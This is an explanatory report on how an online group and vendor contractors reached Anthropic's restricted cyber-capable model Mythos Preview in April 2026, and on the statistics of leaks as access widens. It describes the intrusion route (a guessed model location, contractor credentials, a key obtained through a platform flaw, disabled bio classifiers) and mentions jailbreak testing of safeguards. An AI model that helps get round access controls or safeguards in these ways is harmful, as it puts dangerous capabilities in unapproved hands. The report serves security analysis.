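# Unauthorised access to restricted AI models by people who say they mean no harm, and whether such models can be contained

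## What a restricted model is and what has to be contained

A restricted model is an AI model that its developer offers only to approved organisations because others could misuse it. Most commercial models are open to anyone who creates an account and pays, but developers of a few very capable models vet each customer first. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and declined to put on general sale, largely because it is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI also vets security researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

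Such a scheme works only if the people left out stay out. Containment is the task of keeping a restricted model, copies of it and its dangerous abilities away from people whom the developer has not approved. (Researchers also use the word for keeping a model from breaking out of a test environment, which is a different problem.)

Containment of Mythos Preview failed on the first day. A small online group got in through a contractor's environment and said it was motivated by curiosity, as The Next Web reported in *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). This was unauthorised access, meaning use of a model by someone without permission from the developer or an approved partner. It raises questions about whether containment can last as a developer gives more organisations access, what an intruder's claim of good intent proves, and what anyone can do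 once a model has leaked.

### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits used to take expertise that few people had, which is partly why serious flaws could go unnoticed for decades in widely used programs.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the model. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection, and gave Mythos Preview a short prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It either reported that it had found nothing or returned a bug report with a working demonstration. The researchers ran many copies at once,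 each on a different file, and had a final copy judge whether each report was real and interesting.

With this fairly simple set-up, the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. While OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of the stretches the receiving computer has not yet acknowledged. The code checked where an acknowledgement ended but not where it began. An attacker could choose a starting number about two billion away from the genuine range, which would make the arithmetic overflow, and the code would treat that number as both below the missing stretch and above everything acknowledged so far. It would then delete the only entry in its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash the machine. A thousand runs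 on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks, or exploits, than about its skill at finding flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names its skill at developing exploits as one of the main reasons for limiting the model's release. Given a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so not all of those exploits would have worked against a real user. But Carlini and colleagues also reported a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and got past such defences. They described Anthropic engineers without security training who asked for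 an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

Much of this is hard for outsiders to check. When Anthropic published, maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the vulnerabilities, so for many of the rest the company released only cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will let it prove later that it had the details in April. Anthropic also sells the model, and describing its dangers also presents it as powerful.

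The most useful outside evidence comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in breaking into a target, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it initial access, but could not say whether well-defended networks would withstand it. This finding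 is narrower than Anthropic's, but it supports the central claim that the model can carry out a long attack by itself.

### Why Anthropic sold it to some and refused others

Tools for finding vulnerabilities are dual-use, meaning they help both defenders and attackers. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often has to see an exploit to know how urgent the repair is. An attacker also wants to find the flaw and have an exploit for it. If a developer withholds a model that can find vulnerabilities from everyone, the flaws stay in place until somebody else builds a similar model, but if it releases the model to everyone, attackers can use the flaws before maintainers have fixed them.

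Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They point to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but they now do much of the routine work of securing open-source code. In the short run, Carlini and colleagues think attackers could have the advantage if developers release models carelessly. Anthropic chose selective access for that period.

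No rule required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the company stated that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its commitments on catastrophic risk. Anthropic restricted the model on its own judgement and could revise that decision.

Anthropic admitted users through *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its twelve named launch partners were Anthropic itself, seven large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon's cloud business), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could scan their own code and open-source code. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners would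 share what they learned with the wider industry. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens received. Partners could reach the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but chose not to block those that looked dangerous, because legitimate defenders have to make such requests too. Protection therefore depended almost entirely on whom Anthropic admitted. Nothing would have automatically blocked an outsider who gained the same access as a partner.

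On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Axios described organisations lobbying the company for two months to get in. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. Within two months, the short, partly public list had grown to about 200 organisations, most of which outsiders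 could not identify.

### One model, two products

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the public, and Mythos 5 went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, both have the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and differ only in their safeguards.

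Those safeguards are mainly classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what passes between the user and the model. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of Fable 5. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic said under 5% of sessions were affected. It lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for approved users of Mythos 5.

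The table below uses Anthropic's published figures to compare the models with safeguards off. Opus 4.8 is the relevant comparison for the public, because a Fable 5 user who asks for help with hacking gets help at roughly the level of Opus 4.8.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| Causing a memory-safety crash in open-source software, without clues | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
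| Building a full working exploit for Firefox | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

Anthropic's restricted model is modestly better than its publicly available models at finding flaws and enormously better at exploiting them. So Anthropic is mostly withholding the ability to build exploits, which fits the reason Cheng and colleagues gave for the original restriction.

The public release was abrupt. Anthropic had written in a *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and on 2 June it still described those safeguards as something it had yet to develop. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that the company had restricted the model to a handful of organisations less than three months before selling a public version. To support the change, Anthropic cited more than 1,000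 hours in which outside testers tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal one works as if the safeguards were absent. Anthropic also disclosed that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

On 9 November, Anthropic again put one model on sale under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine can now apply for the Mythos version through verification programmes. Giving checked users abilities withheld from everyone else is called trusted access. Anthropic announced in October that it would move Glasswing's members into one tier of its cybersecurity programme.

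### Interface access, weights and ability

Whether anyone can undo a leak depends on what leaked: access to the interface, a copy of the weights, or the ability itself.

Interface access means sending requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers. Glasswing's partners had this kind of access, and the group in April obtained it. The operator can withdraw it by cancelling an account, closing the route an intruder used, or switching the model off. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone from 12 June until 1 July because the US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals away from both models and it could not reliably check nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). These measures are crude, and an operator can direct them at an intruder only after noticing one. They also don't remove what the intruder has already received. An exploit saved to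 a laptop still works after the account is cancelled, until the maker of the vulnerable software issues a fix and users install it.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 is also a failure at the interface. A user with a legitimate account reaches abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for others, and the company can respond by repairing the classifier or closing the account. It can also offer a more limited interface from the start. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic called direct access the riskiest arrangement and described products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a suggested patch or a security alert.

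Weights are much harder to contain. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer, so there is no account to cancel and the developer sees none of the requests. The copy would not include the classifiers, which are separate systems. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, a thief who copied the public model's weights would in effect have the restricted model. The model's own training would still provide some resistance to misuse, but probably not for long. Some developers deliberately publish their weights for anyone to download. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warned that others can retrain these open-weight models to get around built-in safeguards, and that nobody can contain them after release. The same would apply to a stolen copy that its holder passed on. A court or a police force might seize one copy, but could not establish that it was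 the only one.

The ability to attack software can spread without a leak. Carlini and colleagues did not train Mythos Preview specifically for this. Its skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which every leading developer is pursuing, and distillation can help those who are behind catch up faster. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that lag holds for hacking skills, which it may not, anyone could download something comparable to Mythos Preview by about April 2027.

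Anthropic cannot take back an ability that someone else has built. It can make distillation harder, and a government can restrict the developers it has authority over. Beyond that, the useful response is to fix the vulnerable software before the ability becomes common, which is mainly the job of the software's maintainers.

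## How an online group reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

The group that used Mythos Preview without permission had interface access to the model, and nobody has reported that the group obtained anything more. Almost everything public about how the group got in comes from one article, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), and from a single anonymous person who spoke to its reporter, Rachel Metz. Other outlets retold the story within days, and some altered it. Anthropic said little at the time. In August it disclosed what was probably the same incident, with details that fill in parts of Bloomberg's account and are hard to reconcile with others.

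### The route in

The users belonged to a private channel on the chat platform Discord, where members look for information about unreleased AI models. They run bots that search sites such as GitHub, where programmers store code, for details that developers have left exposed. The longest public extract from Bloomberg's article, in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, shows fairly clearly the main steps they took to reach the model.

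First, hackers stole data from Mercor, a startup that helps several leading AI developers train their models. The Discord group apparently had no part in the theft. Mercor confirmed that it had been affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a software package that connects programs to AI models. According to Kyars (2026), who drew on the outlet Cybernews, the attackers claimed to hold terabytes of source code, databases and data related to Mercor's private network. The small part of the stolen data that was useful to the Discord group revealed the format Anthropic used for its models' online locations.

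One member also had permission to use some of Anthropic's models, and the software for testing them, through past contract work evaluating the models. Bloomberg withheld the name of the company that had hired this contractor, and its wording shows that the contractor was its source. Many retellings left out that detail, though Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* included it.

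On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, the group correctly guessed where Mythos Preview was from what it knew of the format. An operator can check whether each account has permission for the model it requests, so knowing the location should not have been enough to gain access. No reporter explained why such a check did not stop the group. Perhaps the contractor's permission covered Anthropic's unreleased models in general, with no separate permission required for Mythos Preview. That would fit the source's claim that the group could also reach many other unreleased Anthropic models.

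The group then used Mythos Preview regularly for two weeks, until Bloomberg published its article on 21 April.

### What the source said and what Bloomberg could check

The source told Bloomberg that the group was interested in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". To avoid detection by Anthropic, the source said, its members had sent Mythos Preview no prompts about cybersecurity and had given it tasks such as building simple websites. People trying to stay unnoticed would have done the same at first even if they were interested in hacking, so the choice of tasks is weak evidence of good intent.

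Bloomberg viewed documentation and screenshots and watched a live demonstration of the model. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos Preview at the time. But it can't establish what the group had refrained from doing over the previous two weeks, and the screenshots show only the conversations that someone chose to share. Complete logs could show what the group did, but only Anthropic or its vendor would have them.

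The claim that the use was harmless rests on the word of one person, who had supplied the access, asked for anonymity "for fear of reprisal", and had an obvious interest in making the use sound innocent. The source also had some reason to boast. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck compared Anthropic's publicity for the model to a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which hackers compete to break into a target, and said in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) that claiming to have got in would count as success. The live demonstration limits how much the source could have invented about Mythos Preview itself, but there is less evidence for the claim about the other unreleased models.

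Later summaries can make the evidence look broader than it is. *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classed the affair as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported actual harm. That classification relies on press coverage, which in turn relies on Bloomberg's source.

### Anthropic's statement in April

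An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" and that the claimed access was in "one of our third-party vendor environments". The company said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

In this statement, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the group had used the model. It did not say what the users had asked for or whether they still had access, and it did not address the claim about other unreleased models. A company that has just begun to investigate will often have no evidence of wider damage because it hasn't finished looking. The reassurance about Anthropic's own systems also did not address the main concern. The restriction was meant to keep unapproved people from using Mythos Preview, and such people could use it from the vendor's environment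 without touching anything else.

### The August disclosure

On 14 August Anthropic published a Risk Report, its second periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an incident in the report that Anthropic learned of from an outside tip in April. Anthropic investigated and found that a flaw had let a few contractors obtain an API key, a code that identifies an approved user to a model's interface. The contractors worked for data-labelling vendors, which hire people to write and rate material for training AI models, and had used models their work did not require. The access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them.

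Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the underlying flaw the same day. It said that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the flaw was in a data-collection platform, and the access ran through the vendor environment, not the interface Anthropic's customers use.

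Neither account links these contractors to the Discord group, so treating the two as one incident is an inference. It seems reasonable because both accounts involve contractors, a vendor environment, several Anthropic models and about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview in the same month, which would be a strange coincidence if the intrusions were separate. The details differ, however. Bloomberg's contractor evaluated models, had permission to use some of them and guessed a location, while the contractors in Anthropic's version exploited a flaw and obtained a key. Both could be true if Bloomberg's source left out the less flattering details, or if Bloomberg and Anthropic described different stages of the same intrusion.

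If the incidents are the same, the disclosure answers several questions that the spokesperson left open in April. A few contractors had inside access, not just one. Anthropic learned of the intrusion from outside, not from its own monitoring. The tip may have been Bloomberg's request for comment, though neither account identifies the sender. Access probably ended on or shortly before 21 April, two weeks after it began. A brief item in AI Pulse's *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (2026), summarising a June article in The Verge, also reports that the Discord group had access for two weeks before being cut off.

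The disclosure also revealed a danger that had not been reported in April. Mythos Preview was running on this route without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic had left those classifiers off for all traffic through the platforms on which vendors' workers rate its models. The same setting also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have flagged. Bloomberg's source had denied that the group sent cybersecurity prompts, but had not ruled out prompts about biological weapons.

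Anthropic later had another model search the conversations from those eleven months for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people tried to provoke bad answers. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is mildly reassuring about the platforms as a whole, but neither account makes clear whether the search included the intruders' conversations, and a search for biological content would not have picked up requests for help with hacking. Anthropic does not appear to have named the people involved or published what its logs show about their use of Mythos Preview.

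Two weeks after the Risk Report, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described a company-wide security drive that had started in early April. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, partly because Mythos had become a target for "well-resourced attackers". The company did not mention the vendor intrusion there. It conceded that the drive had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, but it was referring to models that had reached the internet during tests.

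### Where the accounts conflict

Reporters disagreed about whether the group used stolen credentials or legitimate ones. According to Bloomberg, SiliconANGLE and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, a member used credentials from their own contract work. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* described a worker who breached a protected environment and then opened the model to colleagues. Breached.Company's *Mythos Inside* (2026) suggested that the contractor's credentials "still functioned", as though the job had ended, while The Next Web reported in April that the contractor was currently employed.

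Bloomberg's wording best supports a mixed account, in which one person with permission to use certain Anthropic models went beyond it to reach Mythos Preview and brought in others who had no permission. A key obtained through a flaw, as in the August disclosure, is closer to a stolen credential. The distinction could affect the group's legal position.

The date of first use is clearer. Bloomberg put it on 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) put it "just days after" the limited release, but also said that the users had been active since launch. Breached.Company incorrectly gave the launch date as 10 April. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* said that the group tried several approaches after the announcement before one worked. That is consistent with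 same-day access only if all the attempts took place within a day.

The "launch day" on which the group got in was the day the public learned of the programme. Anthropic had given its launch partners Mythos Preview weeks earlier, according to *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a critical post about the company's safety commitments.

"Access" describes the event better than "leak", because the model stayed on computers that the group did not control. Fortune's headline, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), could suggest that the group had passed the model around, but the article described people using it. The article also reported on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. That was presumably true when Bloomberg's reporter watched the demonstration, but probably out of date two days after publication.

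### An ordinary vendor failure

Many security specialists found the intrusion unremarkable. Jeff Brown, a faculty member at the security advisory firm IANS, called it "almost disappointing in its ordinariness" in the firm's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the intrusion took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". Companies have long struggled to control what their suppliers' staff can reach. Summer Fowler, also of IANS, recommended that security chiefs treat outside testing of AI models like privileged access to their own live systems, with short-lived credentials and logs of which model each person used.

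The evidence supports this reading better than any other, but the phrase "vendor failure" understates Anthropic's responsibility. Anthropic chose to reach its contractors through vendors, and its own setting turned off the biological classifiers on their platforms. The company had also made mistakes in the preceding weeks that involved no contractor. It had left a database open to the public, from which Fortune learned that Mythos existed, and had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code.

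The timing was also embarrassing. On the day of Bloomberg's report, Axios reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, did not have access to Mythos Preview. Tech Brew headlined its article *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reportedly had access already, and the Treasury was seeking it. Anthropic was also suing the Defense Department for labelling it a supply-chain risk. The Next Web pointed out that the company's case rested partly on its claim that it rigorously controlled access to its most capable models.

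### Whether hostile states were already inside

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen, given how many people at the approved companies could use the model. He told Fortune that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. John Gruber raised the same worry about Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026).

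The argument is that hobbyists got access to the model, and intelligence services have far more skill and money, so they must have got access too. The August disclosure strengthens the first part. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms where vendors' workers rate Anthropic's models, and the vendors had vetted them without Anthropic's involvement. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. A competent intelligence service could certainly have placed someone in such a job.

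But even if a foreign intelligence service could have got in, that doesn't mean one did. The Discord group existed to find unreleased models and happened to include a contractor with the right kind of access. A foreign service would have needed to place or recruit someone similar, and this route to Mythos Preview was open for only about two weeks. A service might have used another route, but the Discord group's success is little evidence of whether that worked.

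Later reports do not settle the question. In June an unnamed source told the news site Semafor that the White House had restricted exports of Anthropic's models partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos 5, as relayed in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). This gives Lindner little support, because Mythos 5 came out two months after the April intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* identified the company at the centre of the dispute as SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone operator that was an approved Glasswing partner and whose parent group has large business interests in China. The worry was about whom Anthropic had let in, and it provides no evidence that a hostile state had broken in during April.

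Anthropic's own findings are weak evidence that no hostile state used Mythos Preview in April. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, the company wrote that it had found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. It credited safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to do harm. That explanation fits Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards. And if the company needed an outside tip to notice a few hobbyists, its failure to find a careful spy is only limited evidence that there was none. Lindner has given a good reason to think that a hostile state could have used the model, but no public evidence shows that one did.

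### Whether Anthropic had exaggerated the danger

Jake Williams, another IANS faculty member, took the intrusion as a sign that Mythos Preview was less dangerous than Anthropic had suggested. Williams argued that Anthropic had failed to detect the illicit access, and that lacking excellent detection would be "wildly irresponsible" if the model were as dangerous as the marketing implied. Williams concluded that the company was holding the model back mainly because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Gruber left open whether the model was dangerous and Anthropic had made a colossal mistake, or the mistake was minor and Anthropic had misled people about the danger.

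Williams appears to have been right that Anthropic missed the intrusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because companies are sometimes careless with things they sincerely believe to be dangerous. Anthropic has long treated biological weapons as a potentially catastrophic risk, for example, yet it ran vendor traffic for eleven months without the relevant classifiers and failed to notice. Its poor monitoring of vendors is therefore weak evidence of what it believed about Mythos Preview, and even weaker evidence of what the model could do.

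Tests of the model are better evidence on that point. The AI Security Institute found, independently of Anthropic, that Mythos Preview could complete a long simulated attack on a weakly defended network. However, the security startup Aisle took the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small open-weight models, which recovered much of the same analysis, Security Boulevard reported. This suggests that Anthropic overstated how unusual some of its examples were. But Aisle had done part of the work by isolating the code. Anthropic also restricted the model mainly because it could build working exploits, which is harder than analysing a flaw.

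## Why leaks become likelier as more people are let in

David Lindner, the security chief who thought a leak was bound to happen, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview, and that every organisation Anthropic added made a leak more likely. The risk clearly rises as more people are let in, but it is less clear how quickly, and a developer deciding whether to admit 50 people or 5,000 needs at least a rough estimate.

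### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose a developer gives N people access to a restricted model, and each of them has a probability p of leaking it within a year. A leak here means anything that lets an outsider use the model, so it covers selling a login, lending one to a friend and carelessly losing one. Each person has a probability of 1 − p of getting through the year without a leak. If people leak independently of each other, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

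1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% for 50 people, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. The table shows how this changes if each person is ten or a hundred times less likely to cause a leak.

| People with access | p = 0.1% a year | p = 0.01% a year | p = 0.001% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
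| 50,000 | nearly 100% | 99% | 39% |

A developer can also start from the risk it will accept and solve for p. To hold the chance of a leak to 10% with 1,000 people, p has to be about 0.01%, or one person in 10,000 leaking in a year. With 5,000 people, p has to be about 0.002%. When p is small, the risk depends almost entirely on the number of people times p, which is the expected number of leaks in a year. If the number of people doubles, p therefore has to halve to keep the risk the same.

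These values of p are illustrative, because nobody has published a measurement for a restricted model. Lindner's "bound to happen" claim holds if p is around 0.1% but not if it is around 0.001%.

### Adding time

Under the same assumptions, the chance of a leak over t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt). The risk depends on the total person-years of access, so 50 people with access for 20 years pose the same risk as 1,000 people with access for one year.

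The best-known attempt to put real numbers into a calculation like this concerned secrets, not software. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long a conspiracy to fake the moon landings or hide a cure for cancer could have lasted. David Robert Grimes, a physicist then working at Oxford, treated leaks as rare, independent events that happen at a steady average rate. Statisticians call this a Poisson process, and the chance of at least one event within t years is 1 − exp(−t × rate), where exp means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to a power. For the rate, Grimes used the chance that at least one of N people leaks in a year, which gave him:

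L(t) = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

This formula understates the risk for large groups. The expression in square brackets is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, but a large group can produce several leaks a year. Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on a Dutch sceptics' site, notes in a footnote that the rate should be N times p. For 5,000 people with p at 0.1%, Grimes's formula gives a 63% chance of a leak in the first year, when it should be 99%. For 1,000 people, it gives 47% instead of the correct 63%. The corrected version, 1 − exp(−Npt), agrees closely with the simple formula above.

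Grimes made another mistake that attracted more attention. He let N, the number of conspirators, shrink over time as they died, but used it in a formula that holds only when N is constant. As a result, his graphs showed that the chance of a secret ever having come out fell over time. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), posted in the journal's comments, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk from each period separately. The mistake did not affect his main conclusions, which assumed a constant N.

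The correction is useful for restricted models because their number of users also changes, though it usually grows. Suppose each organisation in Project Glasswing gave 25 people access. If there were 50 organisations for two months and then 200 for ten months, their users would have about 4,400 person-years of access, only about 200 of them from the first two months. At a p of 0.01%, the chance of a leak over that year would be 35%, nearly all of it from the ten months after the expansion.

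### Where Grimes got his estimate of p

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each secret had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, then solved for p.

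| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

Grimes used the lowest figure, about four leaks a year per million people, to favour the conspirators. Even so, he found that to keep its chance of exposure below 5% for five years, a group could have only about 2,500 members. For ten years, the limit was fewer than 1,300.

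The headcounts are very rough. Robbins (2017) complained in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the figure for PRISM is the agency's entire staff, including the janitors. If only 300 people knew about the programme, p would be a hundred times higher. Grimes knew his headcounts were too large and chose them because they lower p.

The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because all three secrets came out and secrets that are still intact can't appear in such a list. Hagen (2022) argued in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that this makes it impossible to know what share of secrets fail. Grimes accepted that the bias might inflate p but thought his generous headcounts outweighed it. He may be right, but he had no way to check. An estimate of p from the April access to Mythos Preview would have the same problem, since people study that release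 because it leaked.

The journal's handling editor replied to critics that three estimates were better than none, but the highest is about 60 times the lowest. If 5,000 people have access for a year, the chance of a leak is 2% under the lowest estimate and 71% under the highest, so a developer could use the estimates to justify almost any decision.

There is also reason to expect p to be higher for a restricted model than for a secret. Hagen pointed out that people often talk without exposing anything. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, and little came of it. Edward Snowden succeeded in 2013 because he brought documents. Grimes's p therefore measures how often someone proves a secret to the world, which is presumably much rarer than telling a friend. Someone who shares a login with a friend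 doesn't have to prove anything, because the friend can simply use it.

### People are not alike, or independent

The simple formula gives everyone the same p. In practice some users will be far more careless than others, and they account for most of the risk. Suppose 950 of 1,000 users have a p of 0.01% and the other 50, perhaps at a badly run supplier, have a p of 1%. The chance of a leak within a year is then 45%, compared with 9% without those 50 people. The developer would reduce the risk much more by finding the bad supplier than by halving the programme.

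This fits what happened in April, when the leak came through a vendor rather than the large partner companies Lindner had in mind. The vendors' rating platforms had roughly 50,000 people on them, not all of whom could have reached Mythos Preview. If all of them could have, holding the risk of a leak to 10% for a year would have required a p of about 0.0002%, half of Grimes's most generous estimate.

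People also share systems, so they do not leak independently. If 100 employees use one account, a thief with its password has the same access as all of them, and the operator may struggle to tell the thief from the staff. A flaw in a vendor's platform can expose the model even if every worker there is careful. One way to include such flaws is to count the vendors separately. With 1,000 users at a p of 0.01%, the risk is 10%. If those users are spread across 20 vendors, each with a 1% chance a year of a flaw that lets outsiders in, the total rises to 26%.

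Dependence between leaks can also make the formula too pessimistic. If most leaks come from a few shared weaknesses, they will tend to happen together, so there will be more years with no leak than the formula predicts, but more leaks in the years that have any.

A developer can also lower p. A password that expires after an hour is of little use to someone who finds it a week later, and a login tied to one company laptop is hard to lend. Lindner treats p as fixed while N grows. Anthropic tried to lower p as N rose by setting security requirements for the organisations it added in June, but it is unknown whether p fell enough to offset the growth in N.

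### Why some secrets held by many people have lasted

PRISM seems to be an exception to the tendency of large groups to leak, since it stayed hidden for about six years inside an agency of 30,000. Hagen's explanation is that far fewer people really knew about it. He cited Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how planners divided operations into compartments so that any one leak would reveal little. Some of the people involved were also professional secret-keepers, who should be expected to talk less freely than political staff. In other cases, the secret only had to last until the plan had worked.

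Hagen's case rests mostly on argument, because nobody can list the secrets that are still safe. But compartments are a sensible explanation, and they help explain why a restricted model is hard to protect. A clerk who files one page of a plan can leak only that page, while anyone with full access to Mythos Preview, however junior, can let others use the whole model.

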